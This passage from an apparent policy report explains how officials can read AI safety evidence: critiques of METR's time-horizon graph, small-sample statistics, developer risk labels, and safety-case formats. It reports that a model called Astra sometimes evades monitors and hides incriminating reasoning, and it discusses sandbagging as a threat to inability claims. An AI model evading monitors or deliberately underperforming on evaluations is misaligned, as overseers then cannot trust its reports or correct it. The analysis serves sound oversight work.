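Some critics think the graph is flawed even when it is read correctly. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin focuses on how long humans took to complete the tasks. METR had only about three successful attempts per task in its main dataset, mostly from people in its staff's professional network. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed that few could expect to win. On a handful of problems from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had hired. If the human times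 are too long, every horizon is too long. METR's confidence intervals do not include this error, because METR computes them by resampling the tasks but keeping the human times fixed.

METR accepts much of this but thinks the trend holds. If every human completion time were ten times too long, the whole line would move down but its slope would stay the same. Witkin replies that the errors are probably uneven, since familiarity with the subject may save far more time on long tasks than on short ones. Kwa answers that the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with length would have little effect on the doubling time. This is convincing for the trend since 2019, but less so for recent models, whose horizons depend on the longest tasks. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

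Gary Marcus objects to the 50% standard in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written when some commentators were saying that Mythos had "broken" the graph. He points out that the same tasks would still be hard enough if METR required 80% or 95% success, and that reliability has been the central weakness of generative AI. His objection matters most to readers who want to know whether AI can replace staff. It matters less for misuse, where a model that succeeds half the time may already be dangerous.

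A more serious problem is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, whereas real work involves colleagues, unclear goals and mistakes that are hard to undo. In the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now old, but newer figures from inside the AI companies also show a large gap between benchmarks and real work. Naam calculates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long.

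Part of that gap is probably because company researchers know their own code, while METR's hired professionals were working with unfamiliar code. The figures also rest on the companies' own records, and Naam raised OpenAI's to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Even so, the gap is more than thirtyfold, so readers shouldn't treat METR's hours as hours of office work.

The same company data support METR's finding that AI systems are improving. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that METR's benchmark supports nothing meaningful. METR's graph is decent evidence that AI systems are quickly getting better at checkable technical work. But success in OpenAI's data also varied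 widely with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code, so the graph is poor evidence of how many hours of a particular job AI systems can take over.

METR has since tried to measure some of what was missing. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. The trend on checkable tasks continued, but METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An official who sees only the trend line will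 miss these weaker results.

### What ten runs can show

Many safety tests are too expensive to repeat often, so their results rest on a few runs. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, tests models on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that the model tries to break into. A model that succeeds in three of ten runs has a measured success rate of 30%, but a model with a true rate of 15% or 55% could easily get the same result.

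A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range. The Wilson method, one of several ways to calculate one, works well for small samples. It gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. "95%" means that if testers repeated the set of 10 attempts many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

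Two models with the same true success rate can get quite different scores on a small test. If both had a true rate of 45%, their scores out of 10 would differ by three or more in about a quarter of comparisons. A reader who sees one model score 3 and another 6 will naturally think the second is twice as capable, which may be true, but the gap could also be due to chance. The refusal test in Clark's testimony gives stronger evidence of a difference. R1-0528 refused 4 of 24 questions (a Wilson interval of about 7% to 36%) and one of the Claude models refused 13 (35% to 72%). Those intervals barely overlap, so a real difference between the models is likely, even though neither rate is precise.

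Sample size matters much less to a claim of inability once the model has succeeded, because a single genuine success on the cyber range refutes the claim that the model cannot complete the attack there, whatever the confidence interval. Ten failures are far too few to prove that claim.

### When a model never succeeds

Inability arguments depend on results of zero successes. The *rule of three* is a quick way to judge what such a result rules out. If a model fails all n attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A model with success rate p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

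For the imaginary Model M, the rule gives upper limits of 6% from the 50 hacking problems and about 15% from the 20 volunteers' trials. These limits apply to a single attempt. The table shows what they would mean for an attacker who tries 20 times, if each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success.

| Failures with no success | Highest plausible success rate (3/n) | Chance of at least one success in 20 further attempts at that rate |
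|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 96% |
| 50 | 6% | 71% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

The right-hand column shows the worst case, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. But a developer who claims that a model cannot do a task has to rule out the worst case, and fifty failed attempts are too few to do so.

More runs help only if they cover sufficiently varied tasks. Even three hundred attempts at one problem give little evidence of how a model will do on others. Kwa applies this point to reliability, saying that METR would need around 300 highly diverse tasks of each length to measure a 99% time horizon, or it could miss the kind of task the model fails. In tests for dangerous abilities, a narrow set of tasks could instead miss the one kind of attack at which the model succeeds.

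A developer can strengthen the argument without thousands of runs by testing M on an easier task. If M cannot complete a simple step that every real attack requires, even with generous help, its failure is stronger evidence than failure on a full attack would be. The reader then has to ask whether real attacks do require that step, and whether M was trying, as the rule of three assumes.

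## How risk words, threshold labels and stated uncertainty are read

Officials are more likely to see the label a developer chose to sum up its safety evidence, such as "High", "CB-1" or "very low", than the evidence itself. Some of these labels describe what a model can do without safeguards, and others describe the risk that remains with the safeguards working. A reader who confuses the two may treat a tightly restricted model as an emergency, or think a model has lost a dangerous ability that it still has.

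### What the labels mean

OpenAI and Anthropic both define their thresholds by capability. The last column of the table lists plausible misreadings, but no known study has measured how common they are among officials.

| Phrase | What the developer means | What a reader may take it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| "High" cyber capability (OpenAI) | The model removes an existing bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. | The product on sale is highly dangerous. |
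| "Critical" cyber capability (OpenAI) | With tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. | An emergency is under way. |
| "Cannot rule out" Critical (OpenAI) | Early results are too strong to exclude that the model meets the Critical definition. | There is a remote chance. |
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon. | This is the lowest level of danger. |
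| CB-2 (Anthropic) | The model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. | A model below CB-2 is safe. |
| "Low" or "very low" risk (Anthropic) | Little catastrophic harm is to be expected, given the safeguards. | Harm of any kind is unlikely. |

OpenAI tests for High and Critical capabilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using the best tools and settings it has, to find out what a determined attacker could get from the model. A Capabilities Report gives the results. A separate Safeguards Report covers the protections and the remaining risk, so an official who reads only the Capabilities Report will not learn how the product is protected.

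OpenAI's "High" label means different things in different fields. A model is High in biology if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is High in AI self-improvement if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI treats this self-improvement ability mainly as a sign that larger dangers may be coming.

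Journalists have described these labels as levels of risk. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) wrote of models that present "critical risk", and Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company would decide whether risks reach "high" or "critical". The mistake is understandable because, as Fortune noted, OpenAI had previously promised not to release a model above "medium risk". The revision dropped "low" and "medium" and tied "high" and "critical" to capabilities, so readers who learned the old meanings are likely to misread the new labels.

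CB-1 refers to a scenario with known weapons, and CB-2 to one with new weapons. Anthropic finds it hard to say with confidence whether a model has CB-1 capabilities, so it treats Claude Opus 5 as having them and applies the matching safeguards. A hurried reader could mistake this precaution for a finding that the model has those capabilities.

Anthropic decided that Opus 5 does not reach the CB-2 threshold, although the model did about as well as the stronger Claude Mythos 5 on automated tests. It based this decision partly on an experiment in which each model had 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its single run. Opus 5 had two runs, and produced 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other. Three runs are thin evidence, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not repeated the experiment at scale.

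Developers can also change a threshold's definition while keeping its label. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the threshold for new biological weapons now covers only models that replace scarce experts. He worries that this ignores other ways a model could help. A legislator who compares "below CB-2" in two documents should check that both use the same definition.

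### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The phrase "could not rule out" gives no probability, since a company can fail to rule out something it thinks is 5% likely or 95% likely. In everyday speech, however, the phrase suggests a remote chance.

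OpenAI based its "cannot rule out" statement on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use in which the model acted as an agent. Officials could learn more from those steps than from the phrase, because a company is unlikely to interrupt work on its next model over a remote chance. On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. One case cannot show how often a risk that a developer "cannot rule out" is later confirmed, but it is a good reason not to read the phrase as "probably not".

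### Before and after safeguards

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm for release. The two statements are consistent because the designation describes Astra's abilities, while the conclusion about risk applies to the product with its protections on and its most advanced cyber functions limited to selected users. OpenAI itself decides how much risk reduction counts as sufficient.

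OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company runs its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the filters that protect the product. The 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse therefore doesn't measure the share of attacks that would succeed against the product or the share of ordinary requests that produce harmful answers.

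Risk ratings usually take safeguards into account. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low given our current mitigations". Such a rating no longer holds if someone finds a reliable way around the model's filters, or steals a copy of the model and runs it without them, even though the model's capability label is still accurate.

A risk rating can be higher where a model is less capable, which is the reverse of what a reader might expect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new ones as "low", with substantial uncertainty, although the company judged that its best model could not yet help anyone make new ones. The likely reason is that strong safeguards already covered known weapons, while new ones could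 cause far more damage than COVID-19 and are much harder to assess.

### What "low risk" leaves out

"Low risk" depends on severity as well as probability, though it sounds like "unlikely". As Mowshowitz describes the August assessment, Anthropic defines the risk from its models' own misbehaviour as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people has the same expected death toll as an event certain to kill a thousand.

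The rating also covers only some dangers. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to mean harms on the scale of threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. An attack that closed every hospital in one city might not qualify. None of the four kinds of catastrophe the company rates is a cyberattack, which Mowshowitz finds odd. California law has its own definition of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI warns that its two frameworks may define the term differently.

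It can also be unclear whose risk the word describes. Anthropic assesses both the risk its models add to that from other companies' models and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The added risk can be low simply because a competitor already sells an equally dangerous model. The second assessment is more useful to a regulator responsible for the whole industry.

In July 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of serious harm from its models' misaligned actions, meaning actions the company does not intend, as "very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview". A reader who quotes only "very low" will miss the increase. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised the rating to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz adds that the arguments in the August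 document pointed to "very low", and that Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. A higher rating may therefore reflect greater uncertainty as much as greater danger.

The February summary gives no numbers for its ratings. An earlier Anthropic document, quoted in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), had explained "very low but not negligible" by stating that its models did not pose "a significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to later catastrophes, but "significant" is also vague. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage assessment for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting claims weak. But if Anthropic meant 1 in 100,000 and METR meant 1 in 100, their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand, and readers could not tell this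 from the wording.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for the risk of AI automating research. This is a judgement about Anthropic's argument, so the risk itself could still be very low.

### Why Astra and Opus 5 cannot be ranked by their labels

OpenAI's "Critical" and Anthropic's "very low" measure different things, but a minister who sees these labels on the two companies' models may conclude that Anthropic's is much safer.

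| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5, misalignment | Claude Opus 5, known weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Critical" | "Very low" | "Low but still not negligible" |
| Danger | Cyberattacks | Harmful actions the developer did not intend | Chemical and biological weapons |
| What the developer rated | Ability | Risk | Risk |
| Safeguards counted? | No | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's closest counterpart to Anthropic's ratings is its conclusion that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Even this is hard to compare with Anthropic's "low" rating, because it means the safeguards met OpenAI's own standard, while "low" is a point on a scale.

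Results on a shared test are more useful for comparing models. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 completed 70% of the available steps in one version of the test and Mythos 5 completed 78%. OpenAI reported a perfect score for Astra. The companies may have used different settings. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra's training data included some of the test material, so it built a newer test, on which Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The results suggest that Astra is better at attacking software than either Anthropic model. They do not show whether Opus 5 would count as Critical under OpenAI's definition, because Anthropic does not apply that definition.

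The "Critical" label does not mean that Astra is more likely to misbehave, and an official who reads only the label will miss both good and bad news about the model's behavior. OpenAI called Astra its best-aligned model to date. But it also disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and can sometimes evade monitors when testers tell it to.

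### How people read probability words

Climate scientists have faced a similar problem for longer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, gives its probability words official meanings. For example, "very likely" means a chance above 90%, and "very unlikely" means a chance below 10%.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 people what probabilities were conveyed by the words in sentences from an IPCC report. Readers gave probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists meant, taking "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. Their answers also varied widely, partly with their politics and their beliefs about climate change.

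A larger study, *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014), tested 10,792 members of the public in 24 countries. Some could look up the official meaning of each probability word in a table, while others saw the numerical range printed beside the word. Readers with only the table again gave answers too close to 50%. Printing the range brought answers closer to the official meanings, and this pattern held across languages, though many readers still missed the intended range.

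AI developers often define a label in one document and use it in another. If readers ignore a table in front of them, few will look up "Critical" in a separate framework.

The rest of the evidence applies less well to safety cases. These readers were not officials, and "low risk" combines probability with severity, while "unlikely" covers only probability. If officials read "very low" as closer to 50% than the developer meant, they could overestimate a risk that the developer puts at 1 in 100,000 far more than the climate readers overestimated any probability. Printing a number beside the word helps only if the developer has one in mind, and there is no agreed frequency for AI catastrophes.

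### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Developers might avoid stating their uncertainty for fear of losing trust. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. In five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, 5,780 people read facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Some statements gave a numerical range, and others only warned in words that the figure might be higher or lower.

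People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, mostly because of the verbal warnings. This suggests that a developer who writes "low, but with substantial uncertainty" may lose more trust than one who gives a range.

The comparison is imperfect because the experiments used measured quantities, such as unemployment, while a range for an AI catastrophe rests on judgement. Readers may also react differently when the author has a product to sell. Some loss of trust may be deserved, since a statement of uncertainty should lead officials to rely less on a developer's evidence when that evidence is weak.

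Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) studied readers much more like the officials who receive safety cases. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, they gave national-security professionals hypothetical decisions with the chances stated either in words or as numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, although many in the field had feared that numbers would make decision-makers overconfident.

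A second experiment partly supported the sceptics. When the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate among them. Numbers in a safety case may therefore help the official reading it, but also expose the writer's poor judgement.

This research applies to AI better than the climate studies do, because security officials also deal with single events that have no reliable frequency. But it does not show whether using numbers would make officials more or less likely to favor releasing a model, because they might see the risky action as either releasing it or delaying it while a rival country catches up.

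### Rewriting a risk sentence

Suppose the developer of Model M writes, "The risk of a catastrophic cyberattack using M is low, although we cannot rule it out." A reader cannot tell what counts as catastrophic, what period the claim covers, or whether "low" assumes that the safeguards work.

Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, set out what a fuller statement needs. It should give the consequence and how severe it would be, a range of probabilities, and the strength of the knowledge behind them. For an event without a known frequency, the range expresses what the assessors believe given their evidence. With invented numbers, the sentence about M might become:

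> We estimate a chance of between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 250 that someone without hacking skills will use M, through our app, to shut down a hospital's computer network during 2027. We count only attacks that would have failed without M, and we assume that our request filter and account monitoring keep working. Without these safeguards, we estimate a chance of between 1 in 400 and 1 in 25. Nobody is known to have carried out such an attack, so these ranges are the judgement of six specialists, based on 50 test problems, 20 volunteer trials and a review of past attacks. We consider this evidence weak. The estimates leave out skilled attackers and stolen copies of M.

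Wilson and colleagues recommend comparing such probabilities with those of familiar events. The first range runs from about the chance of flipping twelve heads in a row (1 in 4,096) to about the chance of flipping eight (1 in 256).

The new version is much longer, but an official can now use it. The two ranges show that the developer credits its safeguards with a tenfold reduction, so she can ask for evidence that they work that well. An outside reviewer who thinks the true chance is 1 in 50 can openly disagree. A reader worried about power stations can see that the estimate does not cover them.

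One objection is that the numbers may seem more precise than they are. The specialists could all be wrong in the same direction, and a developer could choose six people who tend to give low numbers. Stating the basis for an estimate makes these problems easier to spot but does not prevent them. Wilson and colleagues offer a report card for presenting this kind of information, but they have not yet tested whether it helps the people who must act on it.

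Numbers also make a forecast checkable in principle, though slowly. If no such attack happened in 2027, that would not show that the developer's estimate was right, because even the top of its range implied a 99.6% chance of a year without one.

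## Diagrams, tables or prose: how layout affects understanding

Even when a developer words every risk estimate carefully, readers may not see how the claims, tests and assumptions in a safety case fit together. The developer can show those connections in prose, a table or a diagram. Researchers have tested how well people understand these formats, but mostly with students and engineers, and on subjects such as computer security and railways rather than AI.

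### One argument in three forms

The argument about Model M is short enough to write out in all three ways. In this version, the developer has turned one of its assumptions into a fourth sub-claim, that users cannot make M much stronger within the year, but has no evidence for it. In prose, the argument might read:

> For the next twelve months, people without hacking skills cannot use M, through our app, to shut down a hospital's computer network. Our review of past attacks and our interviews with security experts show that such people could do this only by exploiting a flaw in the hospital's software or by entering with a stolen password and working through the network. M cannot give them a working attack on a software flaw, since it solved none of our 50 test problems. It also cannot guide them from a stolen password to the systems that run the wards, since no untrained volunteer using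 M got that far in 20 trials on a simulated network. Users will also not be able to make M much stronger within the year. We assume M performed as well as it can in our tests.

A table separates the same material by type:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: for twelve months, unskilled people cannot use M, through the app, to shut down a hospital's network. | Sub-claims 1 to 4 | |
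| 1. Such people have only two routes: a software flaw or a stolen password. | Review of past attacks; expert interviews | |
| 2. M cannot give them a working attack on a software flaw. | M solved none of 50 test problems | M did its best |
| 3. M cannot guide them from a stolen password to the ward systems. | No volunteer got that far in 20 trials | M did its best |
| 4. Users cannot make M much stronger within the year. | None | |

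The third form is a tree, with the top claim above the claims and evidence that support it:

```
TOP GOAL  For twelve months, unskilled people cannot use M,
|         through the app, to shut down a hospital's network.
|
|-- CONTEXT     "Unskilled" means without hacking skills.
|-- ASSUMPTION  M did its best in the tests.
|
STRATEGY  Identify every route into the network and show that
|         M opens none of them, now or later in the year.
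|
|-- GOAL 1  There are only two routes: a software flaw
|   |       or a stolen password.
|   |-- EVIDENCE  Review of past attacks; expert interviews
|
|-- GOAL 2  M cannot give a working attack on a software flaw.
|   |-- EVIDENCE  M solved none of 50 test problems
|
|-- GOAL 3  M cannot guide them from a stolen password
|   |       to the ward systems.
|   |-- EVIDENCE  No volunteer got that far in 20 trials
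|
|-- GOAL 4  Users cannot make M much stronger within the year.
    |-- UNDEVELOPED
```

This tree uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most widely used graphical notation for safety cases according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). A *goal* is a claim, and a *strategy* explains how the writer divides one goal into smaller ones. *Context* supplies definitions and background, and an *assumption* is something the writer accepts without argument. "Undeveloped" marks a part that the writer has not finished supporting.

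A real GSN diagram uses shapes instead of capital letters to mark each type of element. In *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015), goals are rectangles, strategies are parallelograms, evidence is shown in ovals and context in rounded rectangles. One kind of line joins a goal to whatever supports it, and another joins the goal to its context.

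The main alternative, Claims-Arguments-Evidence, uses only the three types of element in its name. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) reports that safety-critical industries favour it because it is simple and easy to trace.

The missing evidence for sub-claim 4 is easy to overlook in the prose, where the sentence about that sub-claim sounds as confident as those around it. The table has "None" in the evidence column. The tree has the "undeveloped" mark, but only a reader who knows the notation will realise that it means evidence is missing.

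The assumption about M's effort causes a different problem, because sub-claims 2 and 3 both fail if M deliberately did badly. The table repeats the assumption beside each of them, so a reader can see what depends on it. The tree shows it only once, at the top, so the reader must know that it applies to everything underneath. But only the tree states the strategy, which gives the reader a reason to ask whether the developer identified every route.

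### Looking things up and tracing connections

In *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, Labunets, Massacci and colleagues compared tables with diagrams in two studies, of 69 and 83 students and recent graduates in Italy and Brazil. The documents described security risks to a healthcare network and, in the second study, also to an online bank. The tables had one row per attack. The diagrams used icons and arrows to connect attackers, weaknesses, harms and countermeasures. Participants had about 40 minutes to answer a set of 12 questions with the document in front of them. In the first study each person used one format, and in the second everyone used both.

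The researchers measured *precision*, the share of a participant's answers that were correct, and *recall*, the share of all correct answers that the participant found.

| | Table | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, first study | 86% | 80% |
| Recall, first study | 89% | 73% |
| Precision, second study | 92% | 82% |
| Recall, second study | 88% | 68% |

The larger difference was in recall. People using diagrams missed about one more correct item in every five. This could matter to an official trying to list every danger a safeguard is supposed to cover.

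These results were surprising given *cognitive fit*, a theory that Vessey proposed in 1991. It holds that people solve a problem better when the format matches the task. Tables should suit looking up individual facts, and diagrams tracing relationships. Every question in the experiment was about relationships, such as which assets an incident could harm, so the diagrams should have had the advantage.

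Labunets and colleagues suggest that a table row also expresses a relationship. To find what a hacker could damage, a reader looks up "hacker" in one column and reads along the row. In a diagram, the reader has to follow several branches and may stop after the first. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. If researchers can call either format the better fit once they know the scores, the theory does little to help a developer choose one in advance.

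A stricter test would make the questions steadily more complex, to see whether diagrams eventually do better. The existing data only partly test this. Labunets and colleagues combined precision and recall into one score, their harmonic mean. In the first study, the table group's average score fell from 0.94 on simple questions to 0.82 on complex ones, such as finding the worst consequence that either of two attackers could cause. The diagram group's average fell from 0.80 to 0.73. The tables' lead therefore shrank from 0.14 to 0.09, and in the second study it barely changed.

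The questions may have favoured tables because they used the names of the element types, which were also the tables' column headings. Participants could also search and filter the tables electronically, though many searched the diagrams too. The researchers' preferences are unlikely to explain the result, because some of them had invented a well-known graphical method and expected diagrams to do better.

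By contrast, a smaller experiment gave weak evidence in favour of diagrams. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Understanding of Safety Compliance Needs with Models* (de la Vara, Marín and colleagues, 2017), 16 computer science students in Madrid read extracts from safety standards for aircraft and railway software. Each student read one extract as two pages of text and the other as diagrams, and had to identify 11 requirements in each. Average scores were 17% higher with the diagrams, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, but the difference could also be due to chance.

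The details fit Vessey's theory somewhat better. No student disagreed that the diagrams helped them understand relationships between concepts, while information about when a requirement applies seemed clearer in text. De la Vara and colleagues suggest combining diagrams with tables. For Model M, a small tree could show which claims depend on which, and a table could list the number of attempts, the tools and the safeguards in each test.

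### Learning to read a diagram

Heavner and Holloway (2017) point out in *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined* that readers have to learn what each symbol means and where to start before they can follow a graphical argument. For assessors who know little about a system, they propose a fully explained text that opens with the conclusion, lists the supporting claims and then argues for each. They base this format on psychological research into how people learn from texts, but do not claim to know whether it works better than the table they also propose.

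People with some technical training can learn a simple notation quickly. *Evaluating the understandability and user acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees* (Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues, 2025) tested diagrams that break an attacker's goal into smaller steps and show the defender's response to each. In its example, a thief who wants to steal the Mona Lisa can enter the Louvre by a door, the museum can fit an alarm, and the thief can try to disable it. The study tested 25 people online and 49 in person, after a short training session. Most had never studied the notation, but nearly all worked in or were studying computing.

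Participants answered 91% of questions about the meaning of realistic trees correctly in the first experiment and 92% in the second. They did worse when they had to change a tree, averaging 61% and 75%. The researchers set a pass mark of 60%. That is low for the yes-or-no questions about meaning, since guessing would get half of them right, but participants scored far above it on those questions. The realistic trees covered familiar crimes, such as burgling a house, whereas an official reading about a biological weapon would have to learn the subject as well as the symbols.

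The experiment tested no other format, so it cannot show that trees are clearer than prose. Research reviewed by Labunets and colleagues suggests that the reader's training matters. In a 2012 study by Ottensooser and others, all participants understood written descriptions of business processes well, but only those with a good knowledge of the graphical notation understood the diagrams.

In *Safety Case Notations* (2008), Holloway expected text to become the main form of safety cases, with diagrams in a supporting role. He found GSN diagrams confusing himself, and noted that lawyers and philosophers, who argue for a living, write almost entirely in prose. That is relevant to legislatures, where many members and staff trained as lawyers. But Holloway had not tested his text formats, and he wrote that apparently nobody had compared safety-case notations in an experiment.

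### What engineers say about communicating

Engineers often value safety cases as a way to explain a system to people outside the team. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners and researchers. Seven said the clear structure helped developers communicate with assessors. One interviewee, who worked for a US certification agency, described using a safety case to explain a design to "somebody who doesn't know anything about it".

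That is close to an official's situation, but the interviewee was describing what safety cases are for, and nobody checked what such a reader understood. The sample may also be unusually favourable, since only nine of the 45 people the researchers invited agreed to take part.

Four of the nine found the diagrams easy to understand. The group rated navigating large safety cases, especially in graphical form, as the most serious challenge. Five recommended adding text and tables. A safety analyst described using small diagrams to show how the argument fits together and text to explain it. Model M's tree has four branches, but a real safety case for a frontier model would need many more and could span several pages.

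Practitioners disagree about how much notation helps. Of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 17 had used a structured notation such as GSN. Many said it helped to organise information, but four had complaints, including one who thought the extra symbols distracted from premises and reasoning. According to *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024), companies typically write their safety cases as ordinary text, where frequent cross-references can interrupt the reader.

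### Liking a format and understanding it

*Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) claims that GSN improves understanding among everyone involved in a project. Such claims often rest on what users report, and people can prefer a format that does not help them. In earlier experiments by Labunets and colleagues, students thought visual methods of risk assessment were more effective than textual ones, although they performed about equally well with both. Sharafi and others found in 2013 that people reading software requirements were as accurate with text as with diagrams, and much faster with text, but preferred the diagrams.

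The Madrid students scored somewhat higher with diagrams, but seven of the 16 disagreed that the diagrams were easy to understand. In Broccia's first experiment, people who understood the trees better also found them easier to use, but there was no such link for overall understanding in the second experiment.

Labunets and colleagues report that participants in the table-and-diagram studies liked both formats equally, but the published ratings for the two formats are identical to two decimal places on all eight questions in both studies. This is probably a copying error, so the ratings are not reliable evidence of what participants preferred.

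A developer that shows officials two versions of a report and asks which is clearer will mainly learn which one they prefer. To find out what they understood, it would have to ask questions about the content, such as whether the tests covered skilled attackers.

### The wording inside the boxes

Every format depends on sentences, and small changes to them can affect understanding. *User-Centered Approach to Designing and Evaluating Controlled Languages in the Nuclear Industry* (Martel, Arguel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on ten rules for writing instructions in the French nuclear industry. The participants were 55 nuclear experts and 34 people with no nuclear knowledge. They read single instructions, some rewritten to follow a rule and some not, while remembering a three-digit number, and then judged whether a statement about the instruction was true. Half the instructions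 came from nuclear procedures and half were about cooking.

Three rules improved accuracy for both groups and both subjects: avoid negatives, write quantities as numerals, and use "X or more" or "X or less" for limits. Limiting sentences to 25 words made no clear difference. About half of the participants skipped the second set of rules, which included the two about numbers, so there is less evidence for those two.

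The rule against negatives is hard to apply to inability arguments, which consist largely of statements about what a model cannot do. Writers can still avoid using several negatives in one sentence. For example, "We cannot rule out that M lacks adequate safeguards" would be clearer as "M's safeguards may be inadequate", and "M succeeded in no fewer than three runs" as "M succeeded in 3 or more runs".

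Experts are poor judges of whether such sentences are clear. Spelling out conditions with "if" and "otherwise" helped everyone with the cooking instructions but did not help experts with the nuclear ones, probably because they already knew what the instructions meant. A developer that asks only its own engineers to check a safety case could miss sentences that will confuse a legislator.

### From students to officials

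Tables plausibly make facts easier to find for officials too. Most of the students in the experiments by Labunets and colleagues described themselves as novices or beginners in security, as many officials are. But most also had some experience with technical diagrams, which many officials lack, so officials might do even worse with a diagram than the students did. The simpler wording rules helped people with and without expert knowledge, so they should also help officials, though the experiment was in French and tested one sentence at a time.

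The high scores for attack-defence trees are a weaker guide to how well policymakers would understand them, because committee members are unlikely to attend a training session before reading a system card and few have a background in computing. An aide who reads many safety cases might find it worthwhile to learn Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), and could then explain the argument to the member in words.

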